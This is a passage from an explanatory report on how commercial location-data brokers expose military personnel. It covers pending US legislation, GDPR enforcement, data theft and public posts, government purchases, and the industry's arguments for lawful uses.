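The House passed the 2027 bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin considering its own version, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recorded no further progress there by 24 July. According to ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the two chambers would probably wait until after November's midterm elections to vote on a compromise.

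A broader proposal, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, was introduced in the House in June and in the Senate in July, and both bills went to committees. Earlier versions of the Act would have banned brokers from selling health and location data to almost anyone. Such a ban would make it much less important to find out who a customer really works for.

### European data protection law

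The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the whole chain from the app to the final buyer. It treats location data and online identifiers as personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as valid consent, for each use. The law protects anyone in the EU, including American soldiers at Ramstein, and applies to foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

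Yet a Florida broker gave reporters a free sample covering millions of phones in Germany. According to the letter from the members of Congress, 12,313 of the devices appeared to have spent time at or near military sites. Companies collected that data more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

Enforcement is difficult partly because each company can say the responsibility lies elsewhere. An app developer may say that users agreed to advertising, an ad exchange may say that it only passed on a request, and a broker may say that its supplier had obtained consent. Regulators have to check these claims company by company, sometimes across several countries. In 2021, Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner under the GDPR for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The case addressed the app that supplied the data, but it could not recover the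 copies that other companies had received.

### Resale, theft and public posts

An adversary who can't buy data directly may buy it through an intermediary, steal it or collect what people publish. The table compares how the measures deal with each route.

| Measure | Resale through an intermediary | Theft from a broker | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising ID off | New records are harder to join, whoever buys them | New records are harder to join | No effect |
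| Location services off | Brokers get fewer precise points | Thieves find fewer precise points | Routes and automatic location tags stop, but captions and scenery remain |
| US limits on foreign sales | Illegal, but a front company can hide the buyer | Little protection | No effect |
| FTC orders | Restrict only the companies named | Deletion leaves less to steal | No effect |
| California deletion requests | Registered brokers must delete the data | Deletion leaves less to steal | Little effect |
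| GDPR | Applies at each sale, but is hard to enforce | Requires security and reporting of serious breaches | Limited effect on people's own posts |

In January 2025, weeks after the FTC announced its case against Gravy Analytics, hackers published a sample of location data stolen from the company. It contained tens of millions of points, some of them at military bases. Anyone could examine the sample without passing a broker's checks or signing a contract. A ban on sales to Iran doesn't help once data has been published. Laws that limit collection and require deletion therefore have an advantage over laws that only restrict who can buy the data.

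Public posts are the clearest gap in these protections. A run shared publicly on Strava can be seen without going through a data broker, and turning off the advertising ID doesn't hide it. The GDPR can restrict a company that collects posts in bulk, but a foreign intelligence service that copies them is unlikely to comply with a regulator.

### When governments are customers

American agencies buy location data from the same industry. In their letter, the lawmakers cite press reports that the Pentagon bought data from Muslim prayer and dating apps, and argue that such purchases encouraged the industry to grow. Senator Ron Wyden's office wrote in a separate letter (2026) that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had recently resumed buying phone location data. It had ended an earlier programme in 2023 after an inspector general's investigation and pressure from Congress.

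Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) argues that this gives the government a reason not to regulate brokers, and also blames industry lobbying. The existing rules partly fit the first explanation. Both export measures leave the domestic market open, the Justice Department's rule exempts official US government business, and the Gravy order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement. But lawmakers worried about Iran would also restrict foreign buyers first, so the exceptions don't prove why Congress has not gone further.

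Government contracts help pay for databases that an adversary can steal or buy through a front company. The Pentagon could reduce that harm by searching the data it buys for its own people's phones and tracing which suppliers provided the records. Members of Congress asked in May whether it was doing this.

Some U.S. lawmakers want to restrict the government's own purchases. The *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, introduced in March, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain commercial data (Congress Docket, 2026). Another House bill would require warrants for location information and add protections for data held by brokers. These proposals mainly protect Americans from their own government. A ban on official purchases would take some money out of the market, but an Iranian front company could still buy whatever remained on sale.

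### The industry's case

Companies that collect and sell this data can point to many lawful uses. Advertising pays for apps that people would otherwise have to buy. Banks use device details to spot fraud, shops measure whether an advertisement brought customers in, and planners study how people travel or leave a city before a hurricane. Academic researchers also rely on commercial location data, and some of them have tested how well it reveals where people live.

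These uses need different amounts of detail. A planner may need only an hourly count of phones crossing a bridge, and a retailer only a weekly total of visits. A bank can use device details to check a login without selling them to a broker. Commuting is harder to study with totals alone, because the researcher has to know that the phone in a suburb at night is the same one in the city centre by day.

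A law could let researchers analyse such linked records on a secure system and publish only totals, while banning brokers from selling the records. A stranger could then no longer get months of a sergeant's movements as a free sample, but a company would still hold the linked records, and thieves could steal them. The law would also make some research slower and some advertising less profitable.
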